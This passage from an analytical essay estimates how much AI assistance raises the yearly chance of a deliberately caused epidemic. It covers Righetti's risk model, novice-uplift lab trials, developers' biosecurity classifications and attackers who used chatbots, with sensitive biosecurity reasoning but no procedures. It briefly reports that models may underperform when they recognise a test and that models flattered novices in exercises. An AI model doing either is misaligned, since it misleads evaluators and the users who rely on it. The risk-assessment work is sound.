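With AI help, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) to about 1% (0.15% to 13%). Expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000, with a range of 1,200 to 305,000. The 11 experts and forecasters who reviewed the model gave medians of 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) without AI help and 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) with it. They had read a draft containing Righetti's numbers, so their agreement is not independent support.

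The ranges with and without AI overlap a great deal, mostly because they depend on the same uncertain inputs. If attackers were ten times rarer than assumed, both central figures would be ten times lower, but AI would still multiply the risk by about seven.

#### Changing one input at a time

In this scenario, Righetti assumes that AI would make novices more skilled, that it would also help people with doctorates, and that more novices would try once they knew their chances had improved. Multiplying his central values gives results close to those of his simulations, and makes it possible to add the changes one by one.

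| Change, added to those above it | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16% |
| Science graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| Other people's laboratory success rises from 0.1% to 1% | 0.56% |
| Doctorate holders' laboratory success doubles | 0.68% |
| Science graduates and others make attempts twice as often | 1.13% |

Better laboratory skills alone raise the estimate to about 0.7%. The rest of the increase comes from assuming that more people would try, which is plausible but unmeasured.

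The increase for amateurs is much larger than the headline increase. People with doctorates account for about three-quarters of the risk without AI. If they are excluded, the yearly chance rises more than twentyfold, from about 0.04% to 0.9%. Some of the remaining science graduates studied biology and aren't really amateurs, so both figures are a little too high.

Righetti also assumes that people with doctorates make attempts more often than novices do, because they are more aware of the possibility and more likely to succeed. Amodei's argument implies instead that newly capable people would be more dangerous than specialists. If everyone in the AI scenario made attempts as often as doctorate holders, the yearly chance would be almost 7%. The assumption about motive therefore affects the result more than whether AI also helps experts.

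Other inputs are uncertain too. The 20% chance that an attack becomes an epidemic comes from multiplying three estimates (40%, 50% and 80%) and rounding the result, and Righetti withheld some of the reasoning because it was sensitive. He puts novices' success rate with practical obstacles at 50% in his text but uses 26% in his tables. Using 50% would raise the estimate with AI from about 1.1% to 2%. One summary table also labels these figures as the share of people "caught or stopped", although he treats them as success rates in his calculations.

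In a further scenario, AI also helps identify more dangerous viruses. The yearly chance of an epidemic then rises only slightly, to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise to 52,000 a year because each epidemic would be worse.

### What experiments have measured

Laboratory success is the easiest of the uncertain inputs to test. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, which the research organisation Active Site ran in mid-2025, four of 77 novices with AI and five of 76 without it completed the core tasks. A standard calculation puts the effect of AI between a loss of about ten percentage points and a gain of about seven. The trial is therefore fairly strong evidence that the models of the time did not give novices the ten-point gain in Righetti's scenario, at least within eight weeks.

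The trial is weaker evidence that AI gave no help at all. So few people finished that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI got further through the procedures at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. Combining all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.6.

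Multiplying the laboratory success rates of both groups without doctorates by 1.4, with nothing else in Righetti's model changed, raises the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.16% to 0.18%. Using 2.6, the top of the range, raises it to 0.23%. The increases are small because AI in this calculation doesn't help people with doctorates, who account for most of the risk.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold improvement. Multiplying novices' laboratory success by five in Righetti's model also roughly doubles the risk. But forecasters have been wrong about such trials. For this one, experts and superforecasters predicted that 27% of people with AI and 12% of those without it would finish.

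The trial may underestimate what AI can do for a determined person. Participants had only four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture of their work for the model to assess. The trial may also overestimate how many people could succeed outside a professional laboratory, because participants could do the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. The models' safety filters were off, so the result reflects what the models could do rather than what their public versions would allow.

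A smaller study's results favoured AI more, but they are much less reliable. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience to make harmless bacteria produce a protein. On the first attempt, three of the five with OpenAI's o1 model succeeded, compared with one of the five with only the internet. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still appear about a quarter of the time. Specialists also helped anyone who got stuck. In early tests, another version of ChatGPT often gave instructions to press a red button that the machines did not have.

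#### Work on a computer

AI has helped novices much more with work they can do on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The AI models often did better alone than with a novice using them, which suggests that the novices hadn't learned to use them well.

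That fourfold improvement can't replace the 1.4 in the calculation above, because answering a question correctly is only part of completing laboratory work. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also concludes that AI has so far helped mainly with digital tasks.

Better AI tools don't always improve even the planning of an attack. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a large study for Amazon in which non-experts planned hypothetical attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties, using either an unreleased AI model or ordinary internet tools. Specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. The researchers confirmed a material improvement in only one of four areas, radiological weapons, and found none in the biological, chemical or nuclear plans. The grades also don't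 show whether an attack would succeed, because nobody had to carry out any part of a plan.

### Stronger models since mid-2025

Much stronger models have appeared since the laboratory trials. Scores on a test of practical virology questions rose from about 30% for OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2024 to about 52% for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. Expert virologists score about 22% on the same test.

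Developers' conclusions are more cautious than those scores might suggest. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as able to give novices meaningful help with known biological or chemical threats, but called the improvement it had measured in biology "modest". Anthropic has applied its equivalent classification as a precaution since May 2025. It kept the classification for Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview in April 2026, but said of Opus 4.7 that it was hard to be confident whether a model had reached that level. In November 2025, Google judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the company's threshold for such help.

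These decisions are poor evidence about the size of the risk, since a company can reasonably add safeguards when it is unsure. The measurements behind them are more useful, and they didn't rise steadily. In Anthropic's trials, people using Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high on written protocols as people without it, and those using Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* warns that a model may perform worse when it recognises a test. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed.

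The leading models at the end of 2026 are stronger again, so the April assessments may already be too low. In Righetti's model, the 2025 trial implies a yearly epidemic risk of about 0.18%, and his scenario implies about 1%. The risk with current models could plausibly fall anywhere between those figures, and only new laboratory trials can narrow that range much. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running one every six months, but cautions that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect.

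### How many people already have the skills

The effect of a better tool also depends on how many people could already do the work without it. The two experts Olvera consulted gave estimates of that number for the United States that differ by a factor of more than 100.

| Assumption | Matt Sharkey | Michael Montague |
|---|---|---|
| People considered | About 100,000 university staff and doctoral students | 400,000 to 700,000 people, including industry |
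| Share with the right equipment | 20% to 30% | 10% |
| Share who know or could work out the method | About a third | 10% |
| Share who could work unsupervised for long enough without anyone noticing | No reduction | 1% |
| **Able people** | **6,000 to 10,000** | **40 to 70** |

Sharkey also assumed that only 75% of the people he considered could perform one basic technique, but his result seems to leave this out. Including it would lower his range to 5,000–7,500, which hardly affects the disagreement.

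Most of the gap between Montague's and Sharkey's estimates comes from whether colleagues would notice. Without the reduction for that, Montague's estimate would be 4,000 to 7,000, close to Sharkey's. The comparison is a little unfair because Sharkey's figure leaves out industry, but the two experts are much closer on how many people have the skill and equipment than on how many could use them secretly.

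AI could help someone work out the method, but a colleague might still ask what they were doing in the laboratory every night. If AI taught the method to everyone who has the equipment, Sharkey's estimate of the number of people able to carry it out would rise threefold, to between 20,000 and 30,000, and Montague's would rise tenfold, to between 400 and 700. Even after that larger relative increase, Montague's estimate would be far below Sharkey's present one.

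Righetti's figures are closer to Sharkey's. He estimates that about 22,000 people with doctorates worldwide could succeed, which implies roughly 6,000 in the United States. Using Montague's estimate instead would remove about 99% of the risk from that group. It would have less effect on the risk from amateurs, because someone working at home has no colleagues to notice. But they would also have to set up a laboratory without an institution's help, and neither expert estimated how many people could do that.

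### Whether knowledge is the main barrier

The experts Righetti interviewed disagreed about how hard the laboratory work itself is. Some thought even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle with a virus outside their specialty, while others thought most novices could succeed with online resources and courses. He notes that many arguments for the importance of hands-on experience rely on cases from the 1980s and 1990s, and that laboratory methods have since become simpler.

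Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, gave Transformer another reason to think that AI could replace some of that experience. He said people may call some knowledge "tacit" only because nobody can remember so many separate facts without years of practice. An AI model can remember them, which would explain how one outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in 2025. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites an analysis arguing that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus.

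Novices may still be unable to follow accurate guidance. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge for untrained people. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, people with AI found it less helpful as the weeks went on, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Transformer reported that in exercises by Google and Anthropic, models sped up experts' research but often confused novices with flattery, missing detail and poor strategic advice.

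Attacks may also be rare for reasons other than a lack of knowledge or skill. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, too few to show what stopped everyone else. If the main reason is that hardly anyone wants to cause an epidemic, better tools would help very few people. Olvera expects little change from AI in the near term, but accepts that automated laboratories could reduce the skill required and that large economic shifts could leave more people angry enough to try.

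The evidence so far suggests that information is no longer much of a barrier for someone with a good AI model, but practical skill still is. Skill could quickly matter less if robots took over more of the laboratory work. The estimate would then depend much more on how many people want to do harm, which trials can't measure.

### Attackers who have used AI

A few amateurs and other lone attackers have already used AI in planning violence. In May 2025, a 25-year-old man set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. The FBI said he had used an AI chat program to research explosives. Prosecutors charged a second man with supplying materials for the bomb, so AI was not the bomber's only alleged source of help. The second man died in custody before trial.

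The bomber's motive is more worrying than the death toll. Writings linked to him expressed anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to have children, which Righetti lists among the beliefs that might lead someone to attempt an epidemic. The case shows that a person with such views can turn to AI for help with a weapon. But he chose a bomb, which someone with the same aims could have used decades earlier.

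Four months before that, a soldier blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel, shooting himself inside the vehicle before it exploded. The explosion slightly injured seven other people. Police said he had used ChatGPT while planning it. He served in the US Army's special forces, so his case is weaker evidence about what untrained people can do.

Neither case shows that AI increased the harm, since amateurs were building deadlier bombs decades before chatbots existed. As more people use AI for everyday questions, more criminals will have used it too, just as most now use search engines. To find out whether AI helps criminals, researchers would need to compare how far offenders got with and without it, allowing for differences in their training.

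### Signals before any mass harm

Several other changes should raise the estimate sooner, so that we don't have to wait for an epidemic to learn that the risk has risen.

| Signal | Level so far | Change that should raise the estimate | Input affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| More attempts | 13 recorded cases since 1993 involving biological agents other than toxins | Several cases a year without better detection | Attempts per able person |
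| Attempts getting further | Individuals acquired a biological agent or toxin in 10 of 48 attempts | Success in at least five of the next ten | Ability |
| Less-trained offenders | About half of the 13 cases appear to involve someone with a science degree | Untrained people getting as far as graduates used to | Novices' ability |
| Better results in trials | No clear gain in completed work with mid-2025 models | A gain of ten percentage points or more | Laboratory success |

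Counting attempts is a slow way to detect a change. Righetti's rates, applied to everyone in his three groups, imply two to three serious attempts a year worldwide, most by people who would fail. The record contains only about 0.4 a year, so either most attempts stay hidden or his rates are too high. If AI doubled the number of attempts and the same share became public, recorded cases would rise from about two every five years to about four. But even without any change, about one five-year period in six would have four or more cases.

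How far attempts get is a more sensitive measure. If individuals' success rate stayed at 21%, there would be only about a 4% chance that five or more of the next ten attempts would succeed. But such a result could also occur because police had started to notice more of the successful attempts, or because a few ricin cases were easier than the earlier ones, so investigators would have to check that the new cases were similar to the old.

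Illegally making drugs, explosives and guns is more common, so these crimes could give an earlier warning. If AI made untrained people much better at difficult physical work, more of them should succeed at these crimes. Police record hundreds of these cases a year, enough to notice a large change in offenders' training or success within a year or two. Changes in policing, prices and the law could produce similar trends, and getting better at a simple process wouldn't prove that the same people could make a virus. Such a change would still be a reason to doubt the old estimates of what amateurs can do.

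Trials can provide the quickest evidence because researchers don't have to wait for anyone to commit a crime. A large gain in a realistic trial should raise the estimate of laboratory success immediately, even if the number of attempts hasn't changed. The estimate should fall if repeated trials with much stronger models still show no clear gain.
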